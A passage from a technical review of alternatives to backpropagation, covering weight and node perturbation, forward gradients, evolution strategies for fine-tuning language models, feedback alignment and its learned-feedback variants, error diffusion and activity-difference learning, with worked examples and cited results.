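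Convolutional networks can reverse node perturbation's advantage over weight perturbation, because they apply a small set of weights at many positions in an image and so can have more activations than weights. In an image classifier tested by Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the lowest layer had 480 weights but 37,632 activations. In *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, they also found node perturbation harder to tune.

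### Noise from everyone else's changes

The cross terms average zero, but on any single trial they are large. For K independent trials with Gaussian noise, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients*, give the variance of the estimate for weight i as

(‖g‖² + gᵢ²) / K

Here ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared derivatives of all the weights. Each weight's derivative contributes a tiny part of that sum, so in a network of W weights the squared signal is typically about 1/W of the squared noise.

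Adding up this variance over all the weights gives the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. For W weights and K trials, it is about 1/√(1 + W/K), or √(K/W) when there are far fewer trials than weights. With a million weights, one trial gives an alignment of about 0.001, 10,000 trials give 0.1, and a million trials give 0.7. Reaching 0.95 takes about nine million trials, whereas one backward pass gives an alignment of 1.

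Baldi and Sadowski used this reasoning to compare learning channels in general. They defined a channel's rate as the number of bits about the gradient that an algorithm delivers to each weight, divided by the number of elementary operations it performs per weight. A full derivative takes D bits, where D is the number of bits the computer uses to store a real number. A broadcast number also has D bits, but all W weights share it, so each weight's portion is D/W. This table leaves out constant factors in the alignment, and N is the number of neurons.

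| Method | Bits per weight | Operations per weight | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change all weights once, broadcast "better" or "worse" | 1/W | 1 | 1/√W |
| Change all weights K times, keep the best change | log K / W | K | √(log K / W) |
| Change all weights K times, broadcast each loss change | KD/W | K | √(K/W) |
| Change one weight at a time, broadcast "better" or "worse" | 1 | W | at most 0.87 |
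| Change one weight at a time, broadcast the loss change | D | W | 1 |
| Change one neuron at a time, broadcast the loss change | D | N | 1 |
| Backpropagation | D | 1 | 1 |

Perturbing one neuron at a time recovers the exact gradient, but a network with ten layers of a thousand neurons would need 10,000 forward passes per training example. Backpropagation gets the same result from one backward pass.

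Baldi and Sadowski prove that no method they compare has a higher rate or alignment than backpropagation, which reaches the maximum for both. No method can send more information about the gradient than the gradient itself contains, and every method needs at least about one operation per weight. A channel could in principle also carry other information, such as the curvature of the loss, but a full description of the curvature has W² entries.

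The theorem is narrower than the phrase "optimality of backpropagation" in the paper's title suggests. The estimates are rough and ignore constant factors, and Baldi and Sadowski allow that other algorithms may scale as well as backpropagation does. They also count a backward operation as equal to a forward one, which they acknowledge describes digital computers and might need revising for other hardware. No known wiring in the brain carries exact errors backwards, so what a backward pass would require there is disputed. The table measures the direction of a single step, not how alignment affects learning time.

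### How much slower learning becomes

The classic analysis is *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, by Werfel, Xie and Seung. They studied a single layer of weights from N inputs to M linear outputs, learning to imitate a "teacher" network of the same shape from a new random input at every step. This case is simple enough that they could calculate the average error at every step exactly.

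Each method's error grows if the learning rate is too large. When each method uses its best learning rate on a network with N inputs and M outputs, exact gradient descent removes about 1/N of the error per example, node perturbation 1/(MN), and weight perturbation 1/(MN²). For the simulated network, with 20 inputs and 25 outputs, the error halves roughly every 14 examples with the exact gradient, every 350 with node perturbation and every 7,000 with weight perturbation. The slowdown relative to the exact gradient equals the number of random values per trial, which is 25 for node perturbation and 500 for weight perturbation. In an earlier analysis, the estimate was the square root of that number.

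When all three methods used the same very small learning rate, however, their learning curves were identical. A random step has a small component along the gradient and a large component across it, but for tiny steps, movement across the gradient doesn't affect the loss. Werfel and colleagues also saw this in a small nonlinear network with one hidden layer. At a learning rate of 0.0004 all three methods matched. At 0.004 weight perturbation failed to reach a low error, and at 0.04 node perturbation failed too. The noise therefore slows learning by forcing the network to take small steps, and the size of the slowdown depends on how sharply the loss rises in the random directions. Werfel and colleagues called their set-up a worst case of sorts, because every direction matters equally in it, and expected perturbation methods to do better on tasks that are effectively low-dimensional.

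Simulations by Oripov and colleagues in 2025, which trained image classifiers of various sizes on FashionMNIST, fit that expectation. The number of trials needed for an alignment of 0.95 grew in proportion to the number of weights for weight perturbation, and to the square root of the number of weights for node perturbation. But the number of trials needed to reach 80% accuracy changed by less than a factor of ten as the network grew more than a thousandfold, to over a million weights. Updating after every trial was faster overall than averaging over trials before updating. In a network of 255,000 weights, both methods eventually matched backpropagation's accuracy of 91.6%.

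The researchers conclude that the time to estimate a gradient is a poor guide to training time. That seems right, but their target was modest. They point out that training the inner layers becomes unnecessary when layers are wide enough, so a larger network may have made the task easier. Training time did depend strongly on the number of classes, which had no effect on the time to estimate the gradient.

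Under harder conditions, weight perturbation again falls behind backpropagation. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports runs from a 2023 master's thesis on a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. After ten passes through the data, weight perturbation reached 90.2% accuracy and backpropagation 97.4%. Weight perturbation needed 450,000 updates on batches of 10,000 images, or 75,000 passes through the data, to reach about 97%. With five hidden layers it reached 73.1% after ten passes, and in a longer run with smaller batches its accuracy collapsed.

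According to Dalm and colleagues, Hiratani and colleagues found that node perturbation needs 100 to 1,000 times more training cycles than backpropagation and is often unstable. Dalm and colleagues improved it by adding a trainable step before each layer that removes correlations between its inputs, because inputs that always rise and fall together are hard to tell apart. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a six-layer network still learned almost nothing with one noise sample per update. With 100 samples per update, a variant that perturbs one layer at a time came close to backpropagation's learning curve, but each update needed at least 100 noisy runs.

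### Forward gradients

Weight perturbation has a further source of error, because changing the weights by a finite amount gives only an approximate slope of the loss. Forward gradients remove this error. The computer picks a random direction v in the space of all weights and, during the forward pass, computes each activity along with its derivative in the direction v. At the output this gives the exact slope of the loss along v, and multiplying v by that slope gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The method needs no backward pass, so it doesn't have to store activities for one.

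An exact slope along one random direction still mixes the contributions of all the weights, so the variance formula above applies unchanged. Qin and Huang measured the effect by training a GPT-2-style language model with 16 million parameters from scratch. Backpropagation reached a perplexity of 150, and a pure forward gradient with four random directions per step reached 2,885.

They then split the network. The output layer, which held 80% of the parameters, got its exact gradient from a formula, and only the layers below it, the trunk, used random directions. Perplexity was 1,733, worse than the 668 they got by leaving the trunk frozen at its random starting values. The likely cause was the optimiser, Adam, which rescales the step for each weight and so took full-sized steps on what was mostly noise. Cutting the trunk's steps to 3% of their size brought perplexity down to 387. As in the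 linear network, a noisy estimate can be useful, but only in small steps. The split method used 35% less peak memory than backpropagation and took 3.2 times as long per step.

The other way to reduce the noise is to let fewer weights share each number. In *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses*, Ren, Kornblith and colleagues (2022) perturbed activities instead of weights and gave the network many separate losses, each for a small group of weights. Their method matched backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and beat earlier backpropagation-free methods on ImageNet. However, the network no longer minimises the top-layer loss directly. In *Towards Scalable Backpropagation-Free Gradient Estimation*, Wang, Markou and Campbell (2025) argue more generally that attempts to reduce the variance have introduced substantial bias.

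### Thirty trials for seven billion weights

Surprisingly, given this background, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned every weight of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters using only 30 random trials per update. Evolution strategies are a form of weight perturbation that scores a population of randomly altered copies of a model, then moves the model by the average of the alterations, weighted by the scores. Earlier versions had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights.

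The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters went from 31.2% to 66.8% accuracy, while the best reinforcement learning method, which uses backpropagation, reached 55.1%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for the best reinforcement learning method.

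By the scaling law, 30 trials over 7 billion weights should give an alignment of about 0.00007. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, reports roughly this alignment. For every unit of distance an update moves the model in a useful direction, it moves the model about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. For long stretches of training, all 30 altered copies scored worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. In so many dimensions, all the random changes have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers their scores by roughly the same amount, and the differences between the scores still reflect the gradient. Following only the best of the 30 copies also worked, but less well than the weighted average.

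Dailey and colleagues' analysis explains why the noise does so little harm. Leaving out random variation in the scores, the expected gain from one update is approximately

α‖g‖ − α² tr(Q) / 2N

where α is the step size, N the population, and tr(Q) the total curvature, meaning how sharply the score falls away, added up over all directions. Choosing the best α makes the gain N‖g‖² / (2 tr(Q)). The number of weights does not appear in this formula. In the linear network of Werfel and colleagues, every weight contributes equally to the curvature, so the total grows with the number of weights and the classic slowdown follows. If a pretrained model is nearly flat in most directions, the total can stay small however many weights there are. In the experiments, the gain per update stopped growing at a population of about 30, even though larger populations still made the updates much less noisy.

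So the large-model results are consistent with the scaling argument. The law about alignment still holds, but alignment stops predicting progress when most directions hardly matter. The comparison with reinforcement learning doesn't contradict the optimality theorem either. The score in Countdown depends on whether a finished answer is right, so it has no gradient that backpropagation could compute exactly, and reinforcement learning also has to estimate one from samples. The trials also took a lot of computation, since a run of 500 updates in Dailey and colleagues' experiments, each testing 30 copies on 800 problems, takes 12 million attempted answers.

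It is less clear whether a network that starts from random weights can avoid the problem in the same way. Dailey and colleagues saw the same pattern with 16 copies in a randomly initialised network of 60,000 weights, but the task was MNIST. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes stable pretraining of a recurrent language model that uses only integer arithmetic, and attributes the stability to very large populations, the remedy implied by the scaling law.

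Even in fine-tuning, researchers disagree about whether the sideways movement is harmless. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that it makes optimisation unstable, and proposes searching only a small space built from directions already known to lower the loss. A population of 30 covers that space far better than the full parameter space, but the directions then have to come from something other than the broadcast number.

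## Feedback alignment, which returns errors through fixed random weights

Training a large network with a single broadcast number is slow, while backpropagation needs exact copies of the forward weights to send errors backward. Feedback alignment sends every neuron its own error signal, as backpropagation does, but replaces the copies with fixed random weights.

### The rule and the first experiments

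Feedback alignment changes one symbol in backpropagation's recursion for the error signals, putting bᵢₖ where the forward weight wₖᵢ stood:

δᵢ = f′(sᵢ) Σₖ bᵢₖ δₖ

Here bᵢₖ is the strength of a separate feedback connection from neuron k in the layer above to neuron i. Every b is set to a random value before training and stays fixed. The output deltas and the weight change Δwᵢⱼ = −η δᵢ aⱼ are computed as in backpropagation. But a hidden neuron's δᵢ is no longer the derivative of the loss, and at the start of training it has no particular relation to that derivative. In the earlier network with two hidden neurons, the correct signal for neuron 1 was the output error times v₁. A random b has the opposite sign to v₁ half the time, and the step then changes w in the wrong direction.

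Networks still learn with this rule, as Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) reported in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*. They first trained a network of linear neurons with one hidden layer to imitate a linear function. Training only the output weights hardly reduced the loss, and sending the same reward to every neuron reduced it slowly. Feedback alignment reduced it as fast as backpropagation.

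On the MNIST digits, a nonlinear network with one hidden layer misclassified 2.1% of test images under feedback alignment and 2.4% under backpropagation, averaged over 20 runs. With half of the forward and half of the feedback connections deleted at random, the error under feedback alignment was 2.4%, even though any given pair of neurons had only a 25% chance of being connected in both directions. A network with three hidden layers of 1,500 randomly spiking units, whose forward and feedback paths ran at the same time, reached an error of 1.8%.

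They also measured the angle between the signal that reached the hidden layer and the one backpropagation would have sent. It began at about 90°, an alignment of zero, and soon shrank, though it never reached 0°. Feedback alignment therefore errs differently from weight perturbation, whose estimate is right on average but very noisy. The random feedback weights add no noise, but they push the updates off course in the same way at every step. Lillicrap and colleagues state the condition for the feedback to be useful as

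eᵀ W B e > 0 on average

where e is the vector of output errors, W the matrix of output weights and B the matrix of feedback weights. This means that the signal Be lies within 90° of backpropagation's signal, Wᵀe. Random matrices do not generally satisfy the condition, so training itself must bring it about.

### How the forward weights come to agree with the feedback

A network with one weight in each layer shows how this happens. The output is y = w₂w₁x, the input x is 1, the target is 1 and the loss is E = ½(y − 1)². With a feedback weight b, the two updates are

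Δw₁ = −η (y − 1) b

Δw₂ = −η (y − 1) w₁

Backpropagation would have w₂ in place of b in the first line. Both updates contain the same factor, −η(y − 1), so for small steps b Δw₂ = w₁ Δw₁. It follows that the quantity

b w₂ − w₁²/2

stays constant throughout training. Suppose b = 1 and the weights start at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −1, so that the feedback weight has the wrong sign. The constant is then −1, so w₂ = w₁²/2 − 1 at every step. The output is too low at first, and the feedback makes w₁ grow:

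| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Loss at its highest | 0.82 | −0.67 | −0.54 | 1.19 |
| w₂ reaches zero | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| End | 1.77 | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |

The first steps increase the error, because w₂ is negative and a larger w₁ lowers the output. But a larger w₁ also increases hidden activity, which makes the updates to w₂ larger. Those updates are always in the correct direction because they follow the exact derivative. They raise w₂ until it has the same sign as b, and from then on the feedback signal also has the correct sign.

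The change in loss at each small step is −η(y − 1)²(b w₂ + w₁²). For a single weight, the condition of Lillicrap and colleagues requires the first term, b w₂, to be positive, but it is negative at the start. The second term, w₁², comes from the update to the output weight and is never negative. The loss begins to fall at w₁ = 0.82, when the second term outweighs the first, although the feedback still has the wrong sign. From the same starting point, backpropagation would make both weights more negative, ending at w₁ = −0.79 and w₂ = −1.27, and the loss would fall throughout.

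Larger networks work similarly. The hidden weights change in proportion to the feedback signal Be, so they accumulate information about B. They also shape the hidden activity, which carries this information into the output weights W, because W changes in proportion to that activity. Lillicrap and colleagues demonstrated this by training the hidden weights alone, then the output weights alone, then the hidden weights again. Hidden-layer learning was effective in the third phase, after information about B had reached W. Lillicrap and colleagues don't consider this a full explanation, and their proofs that the error reaches a minimum hold only under certain conditions. Baldi and colleagues proved that the weights converge in chains of linear neurons of any length.

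The linear network can recover when the feedback has the wrong sign because its hidden activity can be positive or negative. Suppose instead that the hidden neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative, and start with w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1 and b = −1. The output is 0.5, which is too low, but the feedback makes w₁ shrink. When w₁ reaches zero, the hidden neuron and the network both output 0, and neither weight changes again.

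In *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they trained a chain of two model neurons to imitate another such chain. In about half of the runs, the random feedback weight had the opposite sign to the forward weight, and feedback alignment drove the weights away from their targets. Wide networks are probably safer because they have many hidden neurons, some of which receive usable feedback by chance.

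### Sending the output error straight to every layer

Feedback alignment still passes errors down one layer at a time. Arild Nøkland removed this step in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which connects the output directly to every hidden layer:

δᵢ = f′(sᵢ) Σₖ bᵢₖ eₖ

Now k indexes the output neurons, and eₖ is the delta of output neuron k. Each hidden neuron receives the same list of output errors but combines them with its own random weights. Networks trained this way fitted the training sets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in every experiment, but did slightly worse on the test sets than networks trained with backpropagation.

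Baldi and colleagues studied the same arrangement under the name "skipped random backpropagation", and in their simulations it sometimes worked better than the layer-by-layer version. They also found that a neuron's own slope f′(sᵢ), which is local, is important to the rule, but the slopes of the neurons above it are not.

Direct feedback removes part of update locking. A layer no longer has to wait for the layers above to finish their backward computations, so all the layers can update at once. It must still wait for the forward pass to reach the output, and must keep its activities until the error arrives. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimated the time for the backward step in two convolutional networks. It fell from 2.34 milliseconds with backpropagation to 0.25 with direct feedback in AlexNet, and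 from 3.45 to 0.24 in the deeper ResNet-32. These estimates count only the slowest layer, so they assume hardware that runs every layer in parallel. The forward pass takes as long as before.

Each hidden neuron needs one feedback weight per output neuron, so only ten for a ten-class task. But for a task with 1,000 classes, a convolutional layer with 100,000 activations would need 100 million feedback weights.

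### ImageNet and the limits of random feedback

Good results on MNIST are weak evidence that a learning rule will scale, and the first serious test of scaling went badly. In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tried several alternatives to backpropagation on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used locally connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from a small patch of the layer below through its own weights. They avoided convolution because a brain has no known way of keeping the shared weights equal.

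Feedback alignment's first choice was wrong for 93.08% of images (its top-1 error), compared with 71.43% for backpropagation in the same network. Rules that send back target activities instead of errors did even worse, at 98% or more. Bartunov and colleagues couldn't run direct feedback alignment because its feedback weights did not fit into 16 gigabytes of memory. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, feedback alignment had done well except in the locally connected CIFAR-10 network. The researchers thought that better tuning, or network designs not developed around backpropagation, might narrow the gap.

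Feedback alignment also failed on ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) found that a 50-layer ResNet trained with plain feedback alignment had a top-1 error of 98.9% on ImageNet. The angle between forward and feedback weights stayed above 80° in most layers, a cosine below about 0.17, so the forward weights had barely begun to align with the feedback weights, the process that lets feedback alignment train small networks.

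Feedback alignment works less well in deeper networks partly because mismatches between the feedback and forward weights compound. If each layer's feedback weights have an alignment of 0.5 with the forward weights, and the mismatches are independent, an error's alignment falls to roughly 0.03 after five layers. Feedback weights of the wrong overall size also make the errors shrink or grow at every layer.

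Direct feedback avoids the compounding but, according to Lin and colleagues, doesn't adapt to the input. The correct feedback to a layer depends on which neurons above it are active, and that varies with the input. In the earlier example with a rectifying output, neuron 1's derivative fell to zero when neuron 2 switched the output off. A fixed matrix converts the output error into a hidden error in the same way for every image, and the mismatch grows with the number of nonlinear layers in between. Convolution probably makes alignment harder too, because a stack of small filters, each reused across the whole image, has little freedom to match an arbitrary matrix that connects every activation to every output.

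### Learning the feedback weights

When the forward weights can't adapt to the feedback, another option is to adapt the feedback weights instead. One early compromise was sign-symmetry, in which each feedback weight has the same sign as its forward counterpart but not the same size. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) tested this on ImageNet, and Akrout and colleagues quote its top-1 error with an 18-layer ResNet as 37.91%. This is far better than random feedback, but it still requires a mechanism to copy the signs of the forward weights.

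Akrout and colleagues proposed two ways for feedback weights to find their values without copying anything. The first is the weight mirror. From time to time, the network stops learning its task, and the neurons in one layer fire at random, independently of one another and with mean zero. This noise travels through the forward weights to the next layer. A second set of neurons, which form the feedback path, copies the activity at both ends, and each feedback weight then changes by a Hebbian rule, in proportion to the product of the two activities:

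Δbⱼₖ ∝ aⱼ aₖ

Suppose neuron k receives 3a₁ − a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the random activities of two neurons below, each with an average square of 1. Multiplying this sum by a₁ gives 3a₁² − a₁a₂. The first term averages 3. The second averages zero because the two neurons fire independently, so the feedback weight to neuron 1 drifts towards 3, the forward weight. Weight perturbation uses the same averaging to estimate the effect of every weight on the loss, but here it estimates only a single layer's weights, so there is far less noise. A decay term keeps the feedback weights from growing without limit. Akrout and colleagues suggest that the two modes might correspond to waking and sleep.

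Their second method adapts an algorithm that Kolen and Pollack published in 1994. If two weights receive identical changes and both decay by a fraction λ at every step, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ each time. With λ = 0.001, less than 1% of the original gap remains after 5,000 steps. To make the changes identical, each synapse multiplies the same two signals, the activity aⱼ of the lower neuron and the error δₖ of the upper one:

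Δwₖⱼ = −η δₖ aⱼ − λ wₖⱼ

Δbⱼₖ = −η aⱼ δₖ − λ bⱼₖ

For the feedback synapse, δₖ is the incoming signal and aⱼ is the teaching signal, which the forward path has to deliver. Baldi and colleagues had earlier tried adapting the feedback path using the same product but no decay.

This table gives Akrout and colleagues' top-1 errors on ImageNet:

| Feedback weights | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
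| Exact copies (backpropagation) | 30.1% | 22.9% |
| Weight mirror | 30.2% | 23.4% |
| Kolen-Pollack | 29.2% | 23.9% |
| Same signs only | 39.2% | 33.8% |
| Fixed random | 97.4% | 98.9% |

The two learned versions are within about a percentage point of backpropagation, and the standard errors are about half a point, so the differences mean little. In the ResNet-50, the weight mirror kept the error signals within 25° of the exact ones in every layer, and Kolen-Pollack brought the angle close to zero.

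These results show that random feedback failed on ImageNet because the feedback weights never matched the forward ones. But both methods produce networks whose forward and backward weights are nearly equal, and Li and Benna (2024) object in *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* that the cortex lacks this symmetry. From published measurements, they estimate that only 31% of connected pairs of neurons are connected in both directions, and that the correlation between forward and backward weights over all connected pairs is about 0.2.

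Product feedback alignment puts an extra population of neurons in the feedback path. Errors pass through a fixed random matrix B to the extra neurons, then through a learned matrix R to the hidden layer. R changes by the Kolen-Pollack product of hidden activity and incoming error. After training, the forward weights match the product of the two matrices, but not either matrix alone. No pair of neurons needs connections in both directions.

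The method works only if BᵀB is close to the identity matrix, so B must not mix the errors of different neurons. A random B comes close if the extra population is much larger than the layer that sends the errors, and Li and Benna made it ten times larger. In a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, product feedback alignment had a top-1 accuracy of 68.46%, or 69.30% when B had exactly perpendicular columns, compared with 69.69% for backpropagation and 64.63% for sign-symmetry. The method needs extra neurons, memory and training time, and Li and Benna don't know of a biological mechanism that would make the columns perpendicular.

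### Feedback that depends on the input

A learned feedback matrix that connects the output directly to a hidden layer still transforms the error the same way for every input. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each hidden layer its own small nonlinear network, which learns to predict the label from that layer's activities. This small network's derivatives, computed for the current input, replace the fixed matrix and convert the output error into the layer's error.

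In a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, ordinary direct feedback alignment reached 72.7% accuracy. Learning the feedback matrix raised this to 73.8%, and replacing the matrix with a fixed nonlinear network gave 76.0%. A learned nonlinear network reached 85.4%, against 92.2% for backpropagation. Combining the two changes gained much more than the sum of their separate gains, which supports the explanation that the feedback has to follow both the input and the changing weights of the layers above.

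The contrast was greatest in ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. On ImageNet, backpropagation reached 73.58% accuracy, the nonlinear method 66.27% and ordinary direct feedback alignment 0.72%, not much above the 0.1% expected from guessing. In a ResNet-32, the same methods reached 69.22%, 61.28% and 44.20%.

These conditions are also easier than they look, because Lin and colleagues divided each network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation within each one, so direct feedback only had to bridge the gaps between modules. When they divided the ResNet-32 into 16 modules, one per layer, the nonlinear method's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for backpropagation. Each small network also trains by its own gradient, which needs a short backward pass, and each layer needs the label as well as the output error. The small networks use up some of the time saved,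 so the backward step is about 2.5 times faster than backpropagation's in AlexNet and 4.4 times faster in ResNet-32.

### Aligning weights in spiking networks and on chips

Kolen-Pollack learning assumes that two separate synapses respond identically to the same signals. Gierlich and colleagues argue that, because real synapses and analogue circuits vary, this replaces the problem of transporting weights with one of transporting weight changes. In a small simulated spiking network whose synapses differed slightly in how strongly they learned, the Kolen-Pollack decay worsened learning at every noise level they tried.

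An earlier spiking paper, *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (Guerguiev, Kording and Richards, 2019), showed that neurons can use the jump between not firing and firing at the threshold to estimate their effect on the neurons they feed. The resulting feedback weights outperformed fixed random ones on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image sets. Gierlich and colleagues object that the method requires a specially timed period of stimulation and several stored variables in each neuron.

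Their alternative, spike-based alignment learning, needs only the times of the spikes at the two ends of a synapse. Suppose neurons i and j are connected in both directions and the connection from i to j is the stronger one. After i fires, j tends to follow quickly. After j fires, i follows less reliably and later. Both synapses are exposed to these spike times, so the difference between the two weights is visible at each of them. With Δt the time from the presynaptic spike to the postsynaptic one, the rule is

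Δw = −η exp(−Δt/τ) if the presynaptic neuron fired first

Δw = +η exp(Δt/τ) if the postsynaptic neuron fired first

Here τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the time between spikes grows. The rule weakens a synapse whose input often appears to cause spikes and strengthens one whose input often arrives too late, the reverse of the usual Hebbian timing rule. If both synapses follow the rule, their weights converge to their average. If only the feedback synapse follows it, its weight converges to the forward weight. The neurons must fire somewhat randomly for this to work, since otherwise a weak synapse would not affect spike timing.

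In the two-neuron chain, feedback weights that started with the wrong sign switched to the right one, and the forward weights then recovered. Gierlich and colleagues also tested the rule in an image classifier with two convolutional and three fully connected layers. On CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the rule was more accurate than feedback alignment but less accurate than backpropagation. It was slightly more accurate than Kolen-Pollack and the method of Guerguiev and colleagues.

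The test isolates the alignment rule. An ordinary network learned the forward weights, a separate spiking network aligned the feedback weights of the fully connected layers, and the computer transferred weights between them. The researchers estimate that a brain would need about 5,000 seconds to look at the 50,000 training images once, while the alignment phase took only 320 seconds of simulated time. In the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), Mihai Petrovici, who led the work, says that the "goal is not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers".

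The method also needs pairs of neurons connected in both directions, a requirement that product feedback alignment was designed to avoid. The wiring between cortical areas determines which of the two methods suits the cortex better.

Engineers can tolerate some weight copying if it is rare. On neuromorphic chips, forward and feedback weights typically sit in separate networks, so backpropagation requires a transfer after every update. In *Frozen Backpropagation*, Goupy, Tirilly and Bilasco (2025) updated the feedback weights only once every ten steps. An 11-layer spiking network trained this way reached 92.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as with copying at every step, and 67.25% on CIFAR-100, compared with 67.45% with copying at every step. Copying only some of the weights at each transfer cut the traffic 1,000-fold and lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on CIFAR-100.

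Gierlich and colleagues regard matching the signs of the forward weights as the most important requirement for feedback weights. In the 11-layer network, copying the signs alone was nearly enough, reaching 91.26% on CIFAR-10. But in a 26-layer spiking ResNet that encoded information in firing rates, it gave 10%, no better than guessing, while frozen backpropagation reached 92.23%. Goupy and colleagues attribute the failure to mismatched sizes. If a forward weight is 0.01 and its feedback weight is 0.99, a neuron with almost no influence receives a large share of the error. Matching signs may be enough in shallow networks, but the results from deeper ones favour matching both sign and size.

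### Error diffusion, which uses no feedback matrix

A network doesn't have to learn or copy the sign of each neuron's effect on the output if that sign is known in advance. Error diffusion, a rule that Kaneko proposed in 2000, fixes these signs in the network's structure. Each layer has a positive and a negative stream of neurons, and all the learned weights are zero or greater. Connections within a stream are excitatory and connections between streams are inhibitory, so training can change a connection's strength but not its sign.

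When a positive neuron becomes more active, it can therefore only raise the activity of positive neurons in the next layer and lower that of negative ones. Both effects raise the activity of positive neurons in the layer after that. With a single output, the sign of the output error then determines the correct direction of change for every hidden neuron, which is why the rule suits yes-or-no tasks.

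With ten classes the argument no longer holds, because a positive neuron tends to raise all ten outputs and the best change for it depends on all ten errors. *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule by assigning each hidden neuron one output, in rotation, and sending it only that output's error. Its two-stream network reached 96.7% accuracy on MNIST and 61.7% on CIFAR-10. Direct feedback alignment without the sign constraints reached 97.6% and 69.1% with about a quarter as many parameters.

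Much of the performance came from adjustments to the basic rule, and the important adjustments differed between tasks. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 71 points when the neurons' response curves were not widened. On CIFAR-10, the crucial step was subtracting the average error for each class over a batch of images, and removing it lowered accuracy by 48 points. Computing that average requires information from other examples, which a synapse would not normally have.

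Yamada and colleagues also used error diffusion in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. Error diffusion beat backpropagation in a simulated running task, scoring 5,494 to 3,520. In Craftax, an open-ended exploration game, it scored 20.9, about the same as direct feedback alignment's 19.8 and well below backpropagation's 27.0.

### The error signal each neuron still needs

All these rules solve or avoid the problem of copied weights, but they still deliver an error to each hidden neuron. The same is true of e-prop, a rule for recurrent networks, when random weights replace the readout weights, as *Local credit assignment through short-term synaptic states in spiking networks* (2026) describes.

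The error signal sent to a hidden neuron must be able to take either sign, and in most of these models it must not change the neuron's own activity. The random feedback of Lillicrap and colleagues affects the plasticity of a hidden neuron's synapses but not its firing. Bartunov and colleagues count this lack of effect on activity as one of the two most serious objections to backpropagation in the brain, because known feedback connections do influence the activity of the neurons they reach. Feedback alignment does not address this objection.

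Lillicrap and colleagues suggest that the activity and error signals might arrive at different times or in different parts of the cell. Li and Benna point to two more detailed proposals. In one, a neuron represents the error in its apical dendrites, the branches furthest from the cell body, and its ordinary input in the basal dendrites near the body. In the other, the rate of firing events represents the activity, and the probability that an event is a burst of several spikes represents the error.

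## Equilibrium propagation and predictive coding, which carry errors in neural activity

Feedback alignment leaves out the effect of the brain's feedback connections on the activity of hidden neurons. Another family of methods relies on that effect. When something pushes the output towards its target, feedback connections carry the push down the network and shift the activity of each hidden neuron. The direction and size of the shift approximate the neuron's error signal. The synapses onto the neuron have access to the shift because it happens in the cell they connect to. In *Backpropagation and the Brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues group such methods as activity-difference schemes.

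### How a shift in activity can equal an error

A chain of two linear neurons, one hidden and one output, shows the principle. The input x is 1, the incoming weight w₁ is 1 and the outgoing weight w₂ is 2, so the hidden activity h is 1 and the output is 2. If the target is 1, the output is too high by 1. Each unit increase in h raises the output by 2, so the derivative of the loss with respect to h is 2, and gradient descent would shift h in the direction −2.

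Now suppose that h can move, and that it settles where this quantity is smallest:

F = ½(h − 1)² + β · ½(1 − 2h)²

The first term works like a spring that holds h near 1, the value its input calls for. The second term is the loss, and β sets how strongly the target pulls. The slope of F is zero when

h − 1 = −2β / (1 + 4β)

| Strength of the pull, β | Settled h | Shift, h − 1 | Shift divided by β |
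|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | −0.400 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.857 | −0.143 | −1.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.981 | −0.019 | −1.92 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | −0.002 | −1.99 |

As the pull weakens, the shift divided by β approaches −2, the value that backpropagation would give. The incoming synapse can then use the update Δw₁ = η x (h − 1)/β, which depends only on its input and the change in activity of the neuron it feeds.

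At β = 1 the shift in h has the right sign but a fifth of the right size. When h has settled at 0.6, the output has dropped to 1.2, so the output error is only 0.2. The shift is that remaining error times the outgoing weight, 0.2 × 2, with its sign reversed. The backpropagation recursion therefore still holds, but at activities that have already moved towards the target. In this chain the direction of the weight update changes little. The steps for the two weights are −0.4 and −0.12, compared with −2 and −1 for gradient descent, a cosine similarity of 0.985. In a network with several outputs, different parts of the error shrink by different factors, so the direction can change more.

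### Equilibrium propagation

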